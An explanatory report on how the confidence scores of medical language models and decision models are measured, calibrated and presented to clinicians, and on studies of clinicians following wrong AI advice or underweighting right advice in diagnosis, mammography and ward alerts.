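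Fluent wording is not evidence of accuracy. As *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* points out, the fluency comes from predicting likely sequences of words, so a false statement can read as well as a true one. A citation that supports the answer is a better sign of accuracy. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the LLM was right 92.9% of the time when physicians judged that at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they judged that none did.

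Researchers have several ways of getting a confidence figure from an LLM, and they usually check two things. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures whether the figure is about the right size. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right in group − average confidence in group|

Suppose 60 answers have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, while another 40 have an average confidence of 75% and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. The AUROC, applied here to answers instead of patients, measures how well the stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

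### Asking for a percentage

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask it for one. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions. They had six LLMs answer each question, then sent each answer back and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the most accurate (91.1%) and had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.063. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less accurate (88.6%) but had a slightly lower ECE of 0.060. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, but its ECE was 0.094 because its certainty scores were too high. GPT-4o had the highest ECE, at 0.127.

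The average calibration error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of this error is due to chance, because each specialty had only 100 questions, but the gap is large enough that a single overall figure could mislead clinicians in specialties where the error is higher.

Newer models are not reliably better at this. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 exam questions, some of which have no right answer. They call their results, reported in the preprint *Jev in Medicine*, preliminary. The model gave a confidence of at least 90% for 93% of its answers, and 86% of those were right. The rest of those answers made up 180 of its 237 errors. Answers with a confidence between 80% and 90% were right only 41% of the time. The model's confidence did help separate right answers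 from wrong ones (AUROC 0.80), but a reader who took "85%" as the chance that an answer was right would have greatly overestimated it.

Other tests suggest that the ratings can be nearly useless. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models that accept pictures rated their confidence in their top diagnosis for 318 cases. The ratings averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and hardly varied with how difficult the dermatologists had found the case. A clinic that referred patients only when the model reported low confidence would therefore have missed the cases the dermatologists were unsure about.

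*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* looked at dangerous errors in explanations of radiology reports. Three older models rated their own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 62% to 100% of these errors. This is alarming, but the ratings could still be informative if the models rated correct explanations even higher.

Most of these studies rate only the top answer, but a clinician reads the whole list. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) asked models to divide 100% among four diagnoses, and several models gave a substantial share to clinically unacceptable diagnoses.

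Clinicians most need a tool's confidence figure when they disagree with the tool, but it may be least reliable then. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired expert trivia players with AI systems built on older LLMs. When the players and the AI gave different answers, using the AI's confidence to choose between them worked about as well as chance. Medicine differs from trivia, but a diagnosis tool's confidence figure could fail in the same way, because it may be high mostly for questions that both the clinician and the tool find easy.

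### Reading token probabilities

An LLM writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues did this in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), using questions from two medical collections, MedQA and AMBOSS. Across models and settings, accuracy was lower where the probabilities were more spread out among the options. This is encouraging, but the comparison is between whole experiments, so it does not show how well the method identifies individual wrong answers.

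It is harder to measure a model's confidence in a diagnosis when it answers in free text. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" begin with different tokens, so they split the probability of one diagnosis. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final answer mostly reflects whether that answer follows from the reasoning, which may be wrong.

Token probabilities also shift with the wording of the prompt. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) used two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Ministral-3-3B, to classify people as having major depression or not. Adding a preamble to the prompt raised the probability of depression that the models gave for both patients and controls. Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) still improved, so a lower ECE does not prove that a model is responding to information about the patient.

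Many hospitals could not use the method anyway. Machcha and colleagues note that OpenAI does not release token probabilities for its reasoning models, and Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho got only incomplete ones from GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched off. According to *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), researchers turned to percentages stated by the model partly because they lacked access to token probabilities. The paper also cites evidence that stated percentages are better calibrated.

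### Training a model to give probabilities

Developers can also train a model to estimate confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes an attempt to improve the stated confidence of two small models that answer questions about medical images. Their stated confidence still could not be used to separate right answers from wrong ones when a question needed several steps of clinical reasoning.

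*Decision models* take a description of a case and a fixed list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. TypeSafe AI released one called Jev in September 2026 and says it trained Jev to make these probabilities match observed frequencies. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a model could check the candidate diagnoses that an LLM or a clinician proposes. The paper compares several decision models with GPT-6 Sol on 172 Spanish exam questions and on 52 case descriptions with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses each. The table combines its results with those of Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, who also used DiagnosisArena, a set of 915 difficult published cases with four options each.

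| Test | Model | Right overall | Answers with confidence of 90% or more | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatology exam (in English) | GPT-6 Sol | 99.4% | 98.8% | 100% |
| | Jev | 91.9% | 76.7% | 98.5% |
| Rheumatology cases | GPT-6 Sol | 76.9% | 44.2% | 100% |
| | Jev | 50.0% | 25.0% | 84.6% |
| MetaMedQA exam | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| | Jev | 74.8% | 52.9% | 93.4% |
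| DiagnosisArena cases | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 71.1% | 91.1% |
| | Jev | 59.8% | 17.3% | 75.9% |

Jev's confidence closely matched its accuracy on the rheumatology exam, with an ECE of 0.01, but on the rheumatology cases its average confidence was 66% and only half its answers were right. Good calibration on exam questions did not carry over to diagnosis, even within one specialty. The case results are imprecise, since Jev gave only 13 answers with a confidence of 90% or more, of which 11 were right, but the drop on DiagnosisArena supports the same conclusion and is based on far more cases.

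On MetaMedQA, Jev was clearly better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol, with an expected calibration error of 0.063 against 0.146. But if a clinic accepted roughly the most confident half of each model's answers, about 94% would be right with either model. To choose which answers to accept, a good ranking by confidence and a threshold set on local data are enough, as they are for a sepsis alert that ranks patients by risk.

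The same stated probability can also correspond to different error rates in different products. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 MedQA questions. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%, depending on the model.

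### Asking again, or asking another model

Because an LLM's output is partly random, a tool can run the same question several times and use the agreement between the answers as its confidence. If eight of ten runs name the same disease, the confidence is 80%. This method does not need access to token probabilities, but it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

Madrid-García and colleagues asked each model every question three times. GPT-6 Sol changed its answer in six of the 52 rheumatology cases. It was wrong in 12 cases in the first run, so it must have repeated at least six of those errors in both later runs. A clinic that accepted only unanimous answers would have kept 46, of which between 74% and 87% were right, compared with 77% of all 52 in the first run. More runs would probably reveal more disagreement. But GPT-6 Luna and Clef gave the same answer every time, even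 though they were wrong in 19 and 21 cases, so repeating the questions exposed none of their errors.

Comparing answers from different models might reveal errors if the models fail on different questions. Jev and Clef were about equally accurate on the Spanish exam and mostly got different questions wrong, so a disagreement between them would often have been a useful warning. Models can also make the same error. GPT-6 Sol missed only one question on the exam, about preventing hip fractures, and four other models also contradicted the official answer. The researchers suspect that the official answer is out of date, but a user could not have known from the models' agreement alone whether the models or the answer key was wrong.

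A second opinion from a weaker model can also raise many false alarms. On DiagnosisArena, GPT-6 Sol was right in 754 cases, and the weaker model, Jev, gave a different, wrong answer in 237 of them. Jev was right in only 30 of the 161 cases that GPT-6 Sol got wrong. In one trial, researchers showed clinicians an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs. Testing whether such ratings are accurate does not show whether they help clinicians.

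### Questions the model cannot answer

The probabilities a model gives to a list of diagnoses add up to 100% even when the patient's disease is not on the list. The rheumatology test also had 18 cases in which the true diagnosis was not among the candidates. For six of the nine models and settings, at least one of these wrong answers had a confidence of 90% or more. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Sol never chose it, and GPT-6 Luna chose it in four of the 18 cases.

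Griot and colleagues had already reported this weakness in 2025, when they created MetaMedQA. The correct response to 162 of its questions is "I don't know or cannot answer", and 100 of those concern an organ that does not exist. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report that in the 2025 study, GPT-4o gave that response to 3.7% of these questions with a plain prompt, and to 44% to 52% with prompts warning that some questions might be unanswerable. In their own test, which included no warning, GPT-6 Sol gave it to 8.6%. These questions account for 148 of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors on MetaMedQA, which explains much of its poor calibration there. It was right on 94.6% of the questions that had a correct medical answer.

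*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, reports a much better result, 56.2% for GPT-5.5. Its prompt also included a question about whether more information was needed, which may have worked as a warning. The prompt's wording therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model's age. If a vendor tests a tool with one prompt and sells it with another, the tool could perform very differently in use than it did in testing.

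It is unclear whether reasoning helps. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 LLMs on unanswerable questions from many fields and found that reasoning training made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer. GPT-6 Sol did slightly better on MetaMedQA with reasoning than without it (8.6% against 4.3%), but the difference was only seven questions.

Machcha and colleagues also deleted details essential to answering a question, which affected the models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. A doctor who types in an incomplete history might therefore get a confidence figure almost as high as with a complete one. The problem is likely to be worst at a patient's first visit, when the doctor knows least. US researchers who tested 21 LLMs found them still limited at initial diagnosis, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models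 are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* adjusts how many diagnoses the tool shows so that the set includes the true one for a stated share of patients, such as 90%. It works with any score the tool produces, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses, the *calibration cases*. It runs the tool on each case and notes the score the tool gave the true diagnosis. It then finds the highest cut-off that 90 of the 99 scores reach, which is 12% in this example. For each new patient, the tool lists every diagnosis that scores at least 12%.

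| Diagnosis | Score for patient A | Score for patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | **81%** | **31%** |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | **26%** |
| Heart failure | 6% | **21%** |
| Pericarditis | 3% | **14%** |
| Pleurisy | 2% | 8% |

Patient A's set contains only pneumonia, and patient B's contains four diagnoses. The 90% comes from counting. A new patient who resembles the calibration cases makes 100 patients in all, and the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any place in the order of those 100 scores. It falls below the cut-off only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10%. In symbols, where C(x) is the set for patient x, y is her true diagnosis and α is the accepted error rate, the guarantee is

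P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for a poor model as well as a good one, but a poor model produces longer lists. If the tool often gave the true diagnosis a score of only 2%, the cut-off would drop to about 2%, and all five diagnoses would appear for both patients. Even a good model produces long lists for hard cases like patient B's, so the doctor gets the least help in narrowing the possibilities when she needs it most. If no diagnosis reaches the cut-off, the list is empty, which *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets as a sign that the case is too unusual to classify.

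The guarantee is an average over patients, so a tool can meet it overall and still do badly for one group. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients with common diseases and 100 with rare ones. If the set contains the true diagnosis for 846 of the first group (94%) but only 54 of the second, it still does so for 900 of the 1,000 patients (90%). *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows how results can vary within one test. It used agreement between repeated answers as the score and aimed for 90% with one cut-off per model. On diagnosis questions, the sets contained the right answer 85% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B, 90% for OpenBioLLM-70B and 95% for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The sets averaged only 1.1 to 1.4 options, but the questions offered few options to choose from.

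A set with one diagnosis can mislead for the same reason. The 90% guarantee applies to all patients together, and sets with one diagnosis may be right more or less often than that. Patient A's doctor may therefore be wrong to conclude that pneumonia is 90% certain.

New patients must also resemble the calibration cases. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines as the cases having the same joint probability in any order. This condition would fail if a hospital set the cut-off on clinic patients and then used the tool in the emergency department, or if a new infection began to spread.

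*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) emphasises that even with suitable patients, the hospital may be unlucky in its calibration cases. The promised 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 cases, the cut-off it gets will usually cover between 83% and 95% of future patients. With 999 cases, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

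Another difficulty with open-ended diagnosis is that no cut-off can include a disease the tool never proposed. In the rheumatology test, AI systems had supplied the candidates, and the true diagnosis was among them in 52 of 70 cases, so even a set containing every candidate would have included it only 74% of the time.

### What a vendor can truthfully claim

Some developers avoid the problem by ranking diagnoses without showing probabilities. The diagnosis tool in *Aletheia* (2026) had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.275 and was worst calibrated for the most critical conditions. Its developers expected clinicians to take any printed probability literally, so the screen shows ranked diagnoses with a proportional bar and a severity label. *MedClarify* (2026) uses confidence scores to help choose follow-up questions for the patient, and its developers found that the scores only had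 to rank the candidates sensibly. A vendor whose scores have passed only a test of ranking can claim that they rank candidates, but should not present them as percentages.

A vendor that prints "90%" beside a diagnosis can truthfully report how often such answers were right in a named test. For GPT-6 Sol in rheumatology, it could say that 23 of 52 answers had a confidence of 90% or more and that all 23 were right (95% confidence interval for accuracy, 86% to 100%). It would also have to say that the true diagnosis was always on the list. To say that a patient has a 90% chance of having the disease, the vendor would need to show that its percentages match outcomes in similar patients, including those whose disease the tool fails to list.

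A conformal set is a list of possible diagnoses. The vendor can state how often the list included the correct diagnosis in tests at the hospital (its coverage) and how long the list was on average, preferably with separate figures for rare and dangerous diseases. These figures apply only to the model version and prompt that the vendor tested. Madrid-García and colleagues warn that remote AI services may change without notice, so a hospital that buys a tool built on one needs to know when the model changes and to see the test repeated.

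## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, when physicians disagreed with the LLM, they were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one. Few studies record the clinician's first answer, so researchers usually have to infer over-reliance and under-reliance from how accuracy changes with the advice.

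### Physicians who received wrong answers from an LLM

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to check their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

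Three physicians who didn't know which group the answers came from graded the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The physician's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

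These averages include the three cases in which both groups got the same advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the groups differed by about 28 points in the other three, which is a large effect given that participants didn't have to read the advice.

Wrong advice still affected physicians who had taken the course. Everyone in the trial had taken it, so the results can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) later tested colour-coded confidence as a remedy.

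### Automation bias or bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of bad information, which would mislead physicians whatever its source. The objection is a good one, because both groups got their advice from the same model. The trial varied whether the advice was right, but not its source. Physicians who relied on a mistaken textbook would presumably have scored lower too.

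To separate the two explanations, a trial would need one group that receives the same wrong recommendations, word for word, labelled as coming from a specialist colleague, and another group that receives no advice. Suppose such a trial gave these invented scores.

| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Right, labelled as AI | 85% |
| None | 78% |
| Wrong, labelled as a colleague's | 74% |
| Wrong, labelled as AI | 70% |

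In this example, the gap between right and wrong AI advice is 15 points. Compared with no advice, right advice adds seven points and wrong advice takes away eight. Wrong advice from a colleague would also have taken away four of those eight, so only the other four are due to automation bias. The 14 points in the real trial could be any mix of these three effects.

Even this design could miss the effect of an LLM's wording. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured wording makes people more likely to accept an LLM's errors, and notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly. If the colleague's advice used the LLM's wording, both groups would read equally fluent advice. Another group could get the same wrong diagnosis in the few words a busy specialist might use.

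An earlier trial at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan did include a group without advice. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 11 physicians read 16 written cases with an AI's list of ten diagnoses, and another 11 read the same cases without the list. The list omitted the correct diagnosis in eight cases. This design can measure the harm a bad list does, but not whether a colleague's bad list would do the same harm.

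A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool may not care much whether the source of wrong advice affects how often physicians follow it, since a misled physician harms the patient either way. The source matters more when the hospital chooses a remedy. If it makes no difference, warning physicians about automation bias will achieve little, and the hospital should work on reducing the tool's errors and making them easier to check.

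### Wrong advice about mammograms and X-rays

Studies of medical images found the same problem before LLMs became common. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

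| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate, which would explain part of the gap. A comparison with unaided readings would show whether they were.

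Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, included an unaided baseline. They showed written cases with chest X-rays to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each patient had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example of the bias, in which the AI looked at irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80. (These results are for clinicians who saw no explanation of the AI's predictions.)

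The harm from the biased model was almost four times the benefit of the ordinary one. If both effects stayed the same size, clinicians would do worse with AI than without it once more than about one prediction in five came from the biased model (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) = 20%).

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. It used the real errors of a commercial tool, whereas both studies above used errors that the researchers had arranged. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers examine mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The final test set had 60 cases. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

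The AI also marked 14 mammograms of healthy women as suspicious, but readers' specificity on these cases still rose from 21% to 39% with the AI's help. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read it alone, and only two did so with the AI. The AI had given the suspicious areas scores of 10% and 35%, and these low scores may have reassured the readers. The readers seem to have been better at dismissing a mark than at finding a cancer the AI had not marked.

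Cameras tracked where the readers looked. When the AI had missed a cancer, they made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 when reading alone, and each fixation was slightly shorter. These differences are small next to the drop of 32 percentage points in sensitivity, so the readers may often have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless.

### Novices and experts

Extensive experience offers some protection against wrong advice. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists, 57 among moderately experienced ones and 37 among very experienced ones.

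The contrast was sharper in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain. Some scans had no aneurysm but carried a false mark from the AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the results don't show that false marks have no effect on very experienced readers.

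Expertise may protect clinicians less against what the AI misses than against what it wrongly marks. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues report that the readers in the Nottingham study, who worked for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience, still missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them. An expert can examine a false mark and reject it, but to catch a cancer the AI has missed, she has to keep searching as carefully as if she had no AI, and her experience may not help her do that.

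### Right advice that gets too little weight

Clinicians also fail to benefit from advice that is better than their own judgement. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would follow it up. The researchers' standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York.

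The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had not used, did improve their accuracy. Distrust doesn't seem to be the main reason the predictions didn't help, because only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and the radiologists' estimates did move towards its predictions.

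To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner, using this equation:

log-odds of final estimate = d × log-odds of own estimate + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1, if she measures this strength after allowing for what she already knows. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when b is greater than d, and *automation neglect* when b is smaller than d.

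Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if not. Her odds should rise to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. If d = 1 but b = 0.5, she treats the prediction as only three times as likely (the square root of nine), and her estimate rises only to 43%.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but this can't explain why it failed to help, because good evidence still improves a decision when it gets half the weight it deserves. They also treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, even though both were based on the same X-ray, and this mistake can make decisions worse.

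Suppose a radiologist is 75% sure of pneumonia (odds of 3 to 1) because of a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI has reacted to the same shadow. The AI's prediction is four times as likely when pneumonia is present as when it is absent. But she has already counted the shadow, so the prediction should multiply her odds by only, say, 1.2, which raises her estimate to 78%. If she treats the AI as an independent opinion, she multiplies her odds by 4 and reaches 92%. Giving that opinion half its weight, which multiplies her odds by 2, still produces an estimate that is too high, at 86%.

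This helps explain why the AI improved diagnoses when it was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so that conclusion depends on treating the opinion of five experts as correct.

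### Physicians who scored below GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, so the physicians who used it missed an even larger opportunity to improve.

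The physicians may well have rejected good advice, as many readers inferred, but the trial does not establish that they did. The researchers refined their prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the full text of each case, while the physicians typed whatever questions they liked, so some may never have received the answers that scored 92%. The marking scheme also rewarded complete written lists of evidence for and against each diagnosis, which an LLM produces easily and a physician with an hour for six cases may not bother to write. The 92% also comes from only three runs through the same six cases.

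*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians have training in AI. These findings don't show that a better model removes the gap between physicians and the AI. The gap could grow if the model improves faster than physicians' willingness to follow it.

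The input to a newer model also matters. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest cases in which GPT-5 was right 76% of the time when given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o was right 27% of the time when it had to read the images itself. Because both the model and the input differed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. But an LLM's score on cases that experts have already described is a poor guide to how often a clinician should follow it without those descriptions.

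### Overridden alerts on the ward

Hospitals have recorded for decades how clinicians respond to computer alerts, most of which use simple rules rather than AI. An *override* is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

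Many of these alerts should be overridden, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians rely on them too little. Most of the Epic sepsis alerts that Wong and colleagues examined were false, so a clinician who judged every case correctly would usually conclude that the patient was not developing sepsis.

A hospital can't tell from override rates alone whether overrides are justified; someone has to review the charts. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014), clinicians overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of 600 overrides to be appropriate. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but the reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

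*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after receiving many. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Workload alone had no clear effect, which suggests that clinicians were reacting more to uninformative alerts than to being busy. Even useful prompts take time to review, and the mammogram readers in the Nottingham study took a median of 34 seconds for cases with four or more AI marks, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

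Clinicians do respond to some AI alerts. TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, asks clinicians to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) examines its use at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Septic patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner than those whose alerts clinicians dismissed, ignored or did not confirm in that time.

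A companion study by Adams, Henry and colleagues covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly. But the study did not randomly assign clinicians to confirm alerts quickly. They may have confirmed faster when a patient's sepsis was more obvious or when the ward had more staff, and either could improve survival without the alert. The studies are better evidence that clinicians will engage with a sepsis alert than that engaging with it saves lives.

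### Language models in live care

The largest study of an LLM in everyday care, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. OpenAI, which made the model behind the tool, took part in the research. The tool checked the patient's record as the clinician filled it in, and showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to view a red warning before continuing, but could disagree with it.

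Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Clinicians with the tool also finished visits with an unresolved red warning about half as often as the others, for whom the tool ran in the background without showing its output. So they must often have changed their plans in response to the warnings, or learned to avoid triggering them. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better.

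These results are encouraging, but they don't show how often clinicians followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Some clinicians ended a visit with a red warning still showing. They may have ignored a real mistake or been right to overrule the tool. To know which, a reviewer would have to judge each warning as well as each visit.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, looked for signs that physicians were copying the work of an LLM chatbot called PreA. It compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's support. A computer program could tell the two kinds of notes apart little better than chance. The notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

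The trial's report calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the LLM's content directly. It is good evidence against wholesale copying. But if the LLM usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians, the physicians' notes would look alike whether or not they had thought for themselves. A few wrong suggestions that physicians accepted would also be hard to detect by comparing all the notes together.

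### What planted errors can show about practice

Experiments with written cases can show whether wrong advice causes clinicians to make mistakes, which studies on the ward can't. The researchers know the right answer to each case and decide at random who gets wrong advice. These experiments don't show how many patients would be harmed in practice, because that depends on how often the tool is wrong, and the researchers chose that rate themselves.

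Suppose a clinician uses a tool for 10,000 patients, and it gives wrong advice about 200 whom she would have diagnosed correctly on her own. If she follows that advice half the time, it misleads her about 100 patients, or 1%. If the tool made such errors for 3,000 patients and she still followed half of them, it would mislead her about 1,500 patients, or 15%. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the altered group's recommendations contained errors, and in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong.

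Clinicians may be more likely to follow wrong advice when errors are rare. Experiment participants who see several errors in an hour may become suspicious, while a clinician who has seen a tool give good advice for months may stop checking it. If so, clinicians in practice would accept a larger share of wrong advice than participants did in the experiments, although they would receive wrong advice less often.

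The mix of patients matters in a similar way. Cancers made up 40 of the 60 cases in the Nottingham study and half the cases in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), but in ordinary screening fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. A reader who expects many cancers may search harder than she would at the end of a long list of normal mammograms.

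The time per case also differs. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes, and those in the GPT-4 trial took about nine. The Japanese trial in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* allowed at most two minutes, which is closer to a busy clinic. With less time, a clinician has fewer chances to notice that the advice contradicts the record. In real care, though, a wrong first diagnosis may be corrected when the patient returns or gets worse, a test comes back negative, or a colleague objects.

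Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Real errors often occur in cases that clinicians also find difficult, while researchers can plant errors in cases that clinicians would otherwise find easy. This problem did not arise in the Nottingham study, which used the commercial tool's own mistakes.

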